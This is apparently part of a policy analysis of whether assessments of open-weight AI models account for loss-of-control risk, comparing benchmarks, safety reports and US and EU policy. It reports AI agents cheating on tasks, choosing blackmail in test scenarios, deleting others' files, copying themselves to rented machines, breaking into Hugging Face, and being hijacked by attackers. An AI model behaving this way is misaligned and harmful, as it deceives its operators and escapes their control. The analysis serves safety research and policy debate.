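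Publishing a model's weights does not change how often that model cheats, so these differences must come from how the developers trained their models. The effect of a release on cheating depends partly on which models people stop using in favor of the new one. A business's cheating rate would rise from 0.8% to 16.6% if it switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to the best of the four open-weight models, but fall from 62.8% to 44.1% if it switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the worst. If equal numbers of users left those two closed models, which average 31.8%, for an open one that cheated 30% of the time, the overall rate would barely change.

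These rates describe models as their developers made them. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch, in a remark Faisal quotes, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." Default behavior matters particularly for a downloaded model, because the user may not add any monitoring. But the test can't show how often a model will cheat after other people have fine-tuned it.

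Gray Swan does not recommend for or against releasing any model. Companies can use its published results to compare models before giving agents real work. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building further tests with Nvidia, which makes one of the models near the bottom of the ranking. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

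The tracker also measures how easily attackers can hijack an agent, and open-weight models again did much worse. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives success rates for attackers of 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The tracker lists hijacking under security because it requires an attacker. Businesses can use both results for the same model because the two risks call for different precautions. For example, keeping untrusted email away from an agent would reduce hijacking but would not have protected the shared file.

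### Agents that change while they work

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers more kinds of autonomous behaviour than the other tests. It evaluates leading models for strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its self-replication tests use escape scenarios to check whether models acquire ever more resources or act to keep themselves running.

For uncontrolled AI research, the framework studies "mis-evolution", which can happen as an agent adds to its own memory and tools. An agent can therefore change after release even if nobody fine-tunes its weights, and an assessor who tested the weights once would miss this. The framework also monitors agents in real online settings such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

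The problem affects closed models too, but their developers can watch for it across many customers. With an open-weight model, only an agent's operators see its memory and tools. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's tools, agent abilities or training change substantially. Developers can do this for their own changes, but somebody else would have to test the changes made later. The developer could help by publishing the tests with the weights.

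### Open weights and loss of control in the scientific reports

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of many governments, each have one section on open weights and another on loss of control. According to the 2025 edition, loss of control would require an AI system to have abilities far beyond those of systems at the time and to use them against human control. It might do so because someone designed it to, or because of a technical fault.

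Open weights could make both causes more dangerous. Anyone with enough money and skill can design such a system more easily by starting from a capable published model. A fault also lasts longer, because it stays in every copy whose user doesn't install the fix. Neither connection appears in the key points of the 2025 section on loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues come closer in the 2026 edition. They mention people who would like to free an AI system from restrictions, and they count access and permissions among the conditions for an actual loss of control. People who can download a model need nobody's consent to free it, and they decide what it can access. But the edition seems to offer little direct evidence that openness raises the risk. Tse and colleagues rely heavily on the edition, including its view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. They still left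 out loss of control for lack of evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers loss of control and open-source models in separate chapters. The chapter on loss of control is based on tests that include simplified self-replication.

The separation is clearest in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which presents open-weight safety as a problem of misuse. Its priorities for open-weight models include testing for the worst misuse that deliberate retraining could make possible, getting models to "unlearn" dangerous abilities, and tracing harmful models already in circulation. It presents loss of control mainly as a problem inside AI companies, which now use AI for much of their own safety work and oversight. The priorities for loss of control include checking that AI systems used to supervise other AI systems are trustworthy,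 and letting outside authorities see what AI systems companies run internally.

It makes sense to start with the companies, since they have the most capable systems first and give those systems access to valuable computers and code. Some of the same research would also help with open weights. The consensus calls for researchers to measure models' ability and tendency to undermine control, and to define clear red lines. A developer could apply those tests and red lines before publishing weights.

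Other priorities in the consensus depend on the operator's cooperation. One is keeping models' step-by-step reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it. Agarwal switched K3's reasoning off in the second setup, and anyone else running the weights can presumably do the same, perhaps just to save money. A monitor would then see only the model's answers and actions.

### What European and Californian rules ask

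According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk and requires the companies it covers to assess and mitigate that risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

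A developer who signs the code and publishes weights can't leave out loss of control by arguing that openness doesn't make it worse. The duty covers all of the model's risk, including the risk that would exist even if the weights were closed. Tse and colleagues' list of risks would not be enough for such a developer.

Mitigating the risk is harder than assessing it, because once a developer publishes the weights, it must rely mainly on the model's training, help from hosting sites, and any precautions users choose to take.

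Under the earlier formula, an open model might have to misbehave only a tenth as often as a closed one to meet the same standard. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployments of a closed model left 0.1 expected uncontained failures. If people stop only 90% of an open model's failures, the chance of a misaligned act has to fall from 1% to 0.1% to give the same result (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1).

Tse and colleagues make a similar argument about misuse. They say that an ability that is safe enough in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one, because more people can modify the model and fewer safeguards surround it. Developers should therefore set lower limits for open release. The same reasoning would apply to the cheating and blackmail rates if anyone set limits for them.

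According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, California's Senate Bill 53 also includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models should identify, respond to and report. A developer can't report an incident on a private machine unless somebody tells the developer about it. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways to find out, such as monitoring modified versions on public hosting sites, sharing incident reports with other developers, and looking for abuse on a comparable hosted service.

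Monitoring the developer's own service should work better for misalignment than for misuse. Careful criminals will use a downloaded copy instead, so the service's logs will show little of what they do. A misaligned model does not choose where it runs. If K3 tends to delete other people's files, it will probably do so on Moonshot's service as well as elsewhere, and Moonshot could warn everyone who has the weights. Monitoring would not catch faults that other people introduced by fine-tuning, or misbehaviour that Moonshot's filter had blocked.

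### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares practice in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It recommends tiered release, with more openness for models that have passed a rigorous risk assessment and that their developers have shown to be safe.

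Stanford HAI's comment to the NTIA argues mainly from misuse, but it puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must show that open models pose a unique risk. This matters for autonomous AI because, under that rule, a lack of evidence about runaway agents favours publishing the weights. If developers had to demonstrate safety first, the same lack of evidence would favour withholding them.

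Taken literally, the stricter rule might block every capable open release, because nobody can yet show that a model will stop when told to after thousands of strangers have fine-tuned it. A workable version would need a specific test for each tier. For example, a developer might have to show that an agent stops when told to in 999 of 1,000 trials, both as released and after several common kinds of fine-tuning.

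Tiers could also help produce the missing evidence. Z.ai's security partners examined GLM-5.3 for hacking risks before the company published the weights. During such a period, a developer could also invite researchers who study misalignment to examine the weights before it makes the irreversible decision to publish them.

### Sixteen open technical problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. It lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment, and monitoring of the wider ecosystem. Elizabeth Seger, who made an early case for caution, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, are both co-authors, as are several members of the UK AI Security Institute.

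None of the five areas is specifically about autonomous behaviour, though they don't exclude it. Most of the work they describe could apply to both misuse and autonomous risk if researchers measured the right things.

In work on training algorithms, for example, researchers want safeguards that survive fine-tuning but have so far had limited success. Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best of these methods. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows as models get larger.

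The equivalent question for autonomous AI is whether a model still stops when told to after fine-tuning. A researcher could measure how often an agent stops on command, fine-tune it on ordinary customer-service conversations, and measure again. This would be easier to do safely than the matching experiment on bioweapons, because it needs no dangerous material. It would also cover the most common case, in which the person fine-tuning the model means no harm.

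Monitoring the ecosystem could also help with both kinds of risk. Developers can embed a fingerprint in a model so that others can recognise copies and modified versions, though Tse and colleagues warn that fingerprints are harder to preserve in open models. If an agent ran out of control, investigators might be able to use a fingerprint to identify the published model it came from and warn other users of that model. They would still need another way to find the machine and the person who started the agent.

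Casper and colleagues' broadest recommendation is that developers be open about their research, methods and evaluations as well as their weights. This openness lets readers check results. For example, Agarwal reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98% of runs, and published the logs so that readers can examine the answers and judge whether the model was role-playing.

### The assessments compared

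| Assessment | Autonomous AI risk in scope | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Yes, in written scenarios without tools | Report a range of results across setups |
| Gray Swan | Yes, as cheating by agents | None on release; compare models using public tests |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Yes, including deception and self-replication | Reduce the risks before deployment |
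| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Yes, apart from open weights | Prepare for loss of control well in advance |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, apart from open weights | No release rule; benefits may outweigh the added risk |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Yes, apart from open weights | Research both subjects |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Assess and mitigate loss of control |
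| *Beyond the Binary* | Mainly misuse | Release in tiers, according to demonstrated safety |
| Casper and colleagues | Not as a separate area | Solve 16 technical problems; share methods and evaluations |

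## How far the choice of scope decides the conclusion

Neither the marginal-risk paper nor the NTIA report gave autonomous AI much space, and neither recommended restricting open models on the evidence available in 2024. The narrow scope may have contributed to that conclusion, but the rule about which side had to supply the evidence mattered more. Neither document seems to have had much influence on American policy since then.

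### From a missing risk to "do not restrict"

A narrow scope could tilt an assessment toward openness. If the assessor leaves out autonomous AI, the survey will find no evidence about it. If the evidence on the remaining risks is also insufficient, the assessor will advise against restrictions, because restrictions require evidence and openness does not. Readers may then take this advice as a sign that open models are safe, even with respect to autonomous AI, which the assessor did not examine.

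The 2024 texts put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The NTIA wrote that limits on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk" because of the burdens they would impose. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to first reduce the uncertainty about particular kinds of misuse. If the marginal risks then proved significant, governments could consider further measures. Their example was strengthening the systems that attackers target, rather than withholding weights.

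Neither text sets a similar test for openness. The NTIA recommended that the government support open models while watching for risks, and mentioned subsidies as one form of support. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the economic benefits are "largely undocumented" and ask competition regulators to measure them, but they don't ask developers to wait for the measurements before publishing weights.

A wider scope would probably not have changed the advice, though. If the NTIA had written a full chapter on loss of control in July 2024, it would have described agents that failed at complex tasks and a few laboratory studies, but it would have had no measurements of how much open weights add to the danger. By the agency's own standard, that was too little evidence to justify restrictions.

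If the NTIA had kept its narrow scope but required developers to show that a model was safe before publishing its weights, the same thin evidence from 2024 would have led it to recommend holding capable models back, or at least testing them first. That would have reversed its conclusion, which changing the scope alone would not have done.

Scope affects the decision more when officials weigh their best estimates than when they demand proof of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings a benefit of 10 and adds 6 in harm from misuse. The harm from autonomous AI could be anything from 0 to 10, with a best estimate of 5. An official who demands proof ignores the autonomous harm, since it might be zero, and approves the release. One who weighs best estimates counts a total harm of 11, which exceeds the benefit, and rejects it.

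The NTIA's plan would have further weakened the effect of scope by giving each risk its own threshold. Read literally, the plan would allow three risks of 4 each against a benefit of 10, even though the risks total 12. Adding loss of control to the list would change the conclusion only if that risk crossed its own threshold.

Scope has more influence over time because it affects what people study. Kapoor and colleagues asked for new research on the marginal risks of misuse. If every funder had strictly followed that advice, the next assessor would have had better data on phishing but still none on runaway agents, and could have called the evidence insufficient again. METR, UK AISI and others did study autonomous behaviour, but government tests of open-weight models have mostly been about hacking, so the evidence on hacking has grown much faster.

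Waiting for evidence also suits some dangers better than others. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. He expects criminals to do some damage with open models and governments to step in before anything much worse happens. He thinks people must prepare for an AI takeover in advance, however, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. If he is right, waiting for evidence is tolerable for the misuse that the 2024 assessments studied but bad for the scenarios that Kapoor and colleagues left out. Lesser failures of autonomous AI, such as an agent that keeps running up a shop's bills, should give plenty of warning.

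### Counting the research but not the danger

Leaving autonomous AI out of scope favors openness, most clearly in how the assessments treat safety research. The NTIA counted alignment research as a benefit of openness without estimating the danger from misaligned AI, and its lists of arguments for and against restrictions have the same gap. Kapoor and colleagues also count safety research as a benefit of open weights but leave AI takeover out of the risks.

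Research on keeping AI under control is valuable largely because AI might escape control. An assessor who excludes that danger as too speculative should therefore be wary of counting the research that reduces it. Suppose publishing a model's weights would add 6 units of expected harm from autonomous AI, and outside research on the weights would prevent 3. The net effect is 3 units of harm. An assessor who counts only the research records a benefit of 3, which makes publication look 6 units better than it is.

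The real error may be smaller, since the same research makes ordinary products more reliable, which is a benefit whether or not AI escapes control. The error also doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. If outside research prevented 9 units of harm instead of 3, the assessor would still overstate the benefit but would be right that openness helped.

### Scope and caution do not always go together

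Leaving out autonomous AI does not reliably lead to support for openness, since many people argue for caution from misuse alone. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most proposed defences against dangerous AI assume that malicious people can't get the weights, and therefore fail for open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The article warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse.

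The NTIA also did not fully endorse openness. It kept the option of future restrictions and rejected a hands-off policy, partly because encouraging openness "may well exacerbate" many of the risks in its report. It based that view almost entirely on misuse and harms to society.

Some people who fear an AI takeover don't oppose open weights. Alexander is neutral, and says that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He knows of none that has made the issue central to its activism.

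The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, believes AI could cause human extinction, and he counts AI escaping its builders' control among the greatest dangers. Yet he calls open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff are testing a new model. He also worries more about leaks than releases. A closed model is only a few terabytes, so one employee with bad intentions could leak it. Developers publish open weights after testing them, and usually after similar models have been available as a service for some time.

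Sanfilippo is probably right about where the first accident will happen, but that is only part of the danger. A laboratory can switch off its own model, as OpenAI did in July, but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Testing before release also protects people only from the dangers it covers.

Including autonomous AI in an assessment doesn't settle whether the assessment will favor open weights. Both sides have cited the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* calls it a live test of the argument that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says the break-in counts against keeping AI inside a walled garden, since it did not involve open weights. The law firm's reading fits the facts better.

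#### Autonomous AI as a reason for openness

Including autonomous AI in an assessment could even strengthen the case for open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which stops outsiders from repeating earlier experiments, and that built-in safeguards can make some research impossible. Both problems would hinder research into why an agent ignores orders to stop.

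Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that because people customise open models, the models' behaviour may vary more between applications, so that fewer applications fail together. Tse and colleagues make the opposite point, that one flaw in a popular open model can affect many applications at once. Which effect is larger depends on whether fine-tuning usually changes the dangerous behaviour, which an assessor could test.

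Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating power creates single points of failure. Sanfilippo thinks the real danger is that a few chief executives make these choices about AI for humanity without the background or legitimacy to do so. Open weights would spread some of that power, though mostly to people whose models are some months behind the leading ones. Accidents with those weaker models might also alert governments before a stronger one caused something worse.

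#### Ten positions compared

| Assessment or argument | Autonomous AI risk | Position on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Left out | Advocates of restriction must show a unique risk |
| NTIA | Mostly an endnote | No restrictions yet; monitor |
| Seger and colleagues | Brief mentions | Withhold some highly capable models, at least at first |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Mainly misuse | Release in tiers, according to demonstrated safety |
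| Tse and colleagues | Loss of control left out | Set lower danger limits for open release than for closed |
| *Open Questions On Open Weights* | Included | Neutral |
| antirez | Included | Open weights are the mildest risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Included, apart from open weights | No rule; benefits may outweigh the added risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Included | Assess and mitigate loss of control, open or closed |
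| Anthropic, July 2026 | Included briefly | No ban; mandatory tests for capable models |

Of the five assessments that mostly or entirely leave out autonomous AI, three say developers should withhold some models or meet conditions before release. Of the five that include it, only two set such conditions. If scope decided the conclusion, the assessments that include autonomous AI should call for restrictions more often than those that leave it out.

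But ten hand-picked cases can't show that scope has no effect. They answer different questions. The NTIA advised a government about a whole class of models, while Tse and colleagues advise developers about one model at a time. The cases also date from different years, and a model that seemed safe to publish in 2024 was much weaker than one from 2026.

The authors chose the scope of their own assessments, and someone who already worries about AI takeover is more likely to include it. That person may also be more likely to favour caution, so even a strong link between wide scope and strict advice could come from the authors' beliefs rather than from the scope.

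Comparing the same organisation at different times avoids some of these problems. When Meta added loss of control to its safety policy in 2026, it also relaxed the rules on what it must do after dangerous results. Other pressures on the company evidently outweighed any effect of the wider scope.

A proper test of how much scope matters would give several teams the same model, evidence, baseline and burden of proof, and tell half of them to leave out the risk of autonomous AI. If the two groups gave the same advice, scope would matter little for that model. Repeating the test with the burden of proof reversed would show whether scope or the burden of proof matters more.

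### Who wrote the 2024 framework

Seven of the marginal-risk paper's 25 authors worked at organisations with a stake in open models or open software. Joelle Pineau was at Meta, Yacine Jernite at Hugging Face, and Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron at EleutherAI, all of which publish open models. The other three were at GitHub, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. If Mozilla's signature covers Mozilla AI, five of these six organisations later signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter supporting open weights.

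This is a reason to read the paper's judgements with some care. Strict rules on publishing weights would hurt these organisations, and people who work on open models every day are likely to know the benefits better than the dangers. The paper openly lists every affiliation on its first page.

But the affiliations don't show that any employer influenced the scope. The two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and most of the others came from universities and nonprofits. The paper acknowledges funding from two philanthropic organisations and a Stanford grant, not from Meta or Hugging Face. It also found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, an inconvenient finding for their publishers.

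Self-interest is a poor explanation for leaving out takeover in particular. A publisher of open models that wanted to look safe would have more reason to play down misuse, which already had victims, than a scenario that even the cautious side called speculative. The NTIA, which had no models to sell, also used the word "speculative" and said very little about the risk.

The other side has commercial interests too. Axios points out that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips and benefits from every additional model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. But the prediction often fails, because OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models and both signed the letter. Knowing who paid for an argument is a good reason to check the evidence for it.

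### What reached American policy

The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out forever, but much of the publicity stressed only one side of this finding. The NTIA (2024) headlined its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". In a fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

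Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had sent comments to the NTIA, reported the agency's finding that the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions but left out the other half of that finding. It also said the NTIA was correct to find many of the arguments for restriction "not supported by concrete evidence". That is true of the evidence available in 2024, but it sounds more like a verdict against those arguments than a request for more research. Public Knowledge did, however, welcome the plan to monitor risks.

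#### The AI Action Plan

A year later, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) called for government support for open models. The plan argues that startups can use them without depending on one company, that businesses can keep sensitive data to themselves, and that scientists need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also aims to make American open models global standards before those of other countries are. Developers would decide whether to publish their models' weights, while the government created a "supportive environment".

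The section on open models names no risks, neither misuse nor loss of control, so the narrow scope of earlier assessments can't explain the omission. It doesn't mention marginal risk or the NTIA report. It gives the NTIA a new job, bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. In 2024 the NTIA had proposed that the government watch these models for danger.

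Elsewhere, the plan treats dangerous AI mainly as a matter of cyberattacks, weapons and security flaws. It directs CAISI to look for hidden backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in systems from rival countries. It also funds research on controlling AI and understanding how models work, because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This research could help prevent loss of control, but the plan presents it as a way to make AI more useful to the military and never names loss of control as a danger.

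The White House based its support for open models on competition, innovation and national influence, so it didn't need an assessment that left out autonomous AI. Earlier assessments may have made officials more comfortable with that position, but nothing in the plan indicates that they did.

#### The open letter of July 2026

The argument resumed in July 2026 after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. According to Anthropic, reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, companies published the open letter. Nvidia's hosted copy lists 25 signatories, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August.

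The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They then turn to cyberattacks and argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They don't mention misalignment or loss of control by name. They come closest when they warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Three days before the letter's date, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of the original signatories, but the letter doesn't mention the break-in.

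The letter also cites no study of marginal risk. It compares open and closed models only in general terms, but it keeps the burden of proof from 2024. The companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". They don't hold the benefits to the same standard. They write that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test the models. Those claims are plausible, but some of the harms that the companies want others to demonstrate first are also plausible.

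Concern about controlling AI appeared in a different letter that week. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. One was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter on open weights. Someone can consistently support both letters, but the companies' letter contains nothing about how open weights would fit with an effort to slow the most advanced AI.

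#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the statement as a response to accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition.

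Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he says whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. His second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that models "may have serious alignment problems". He thinks open weights may make this second danger worse because developers give up control of the models. Unlike the White House and the companies, he names misalignment as a risk, but he says far more about misuse.

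Amodei's argument against a ban shows how easily someone can name autonomous AI as a risk and then leave it out of their reasoning. He writes that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about the second danger, because malicious people are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That reasoning holds for cyberattacks and biological attacks. But an honest business can lose control of a misaligned agent, like the online shop whose agent copied itself to a rented machine. A ban would reduce that risk, at least if the closed models that businesses used instead were better aligned or easier to stop. It might still be a bad policy, since it would take useful models away from everyone else and could push some businesses to worse ones.

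Amodei's preferred remedy does cover misalignment, since he wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He rejects the letter's view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he says, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while the defence takes years. He cites no marginal-risk findings in the main text, and wants people to test whether open models are more dangerous rather than assume the answer.

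Requiring developers to test models before publishing them would change the burden of proof as well as the scope. How strict the requirement would be depends on what happens to models that fail. Alexander notes that Anthropic praised open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic didn't say in its statement what should happen to those models.

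Tests of the model alone can't show whether openness makes misalignment more dangerous, since open and closed copies of the same model would get the same score. To measure the difference, testers would have to fine-tune the model as ordinary users do, run it without the developer's monitoring, and see how long a misbehaving agent ran before anyone stopped it.
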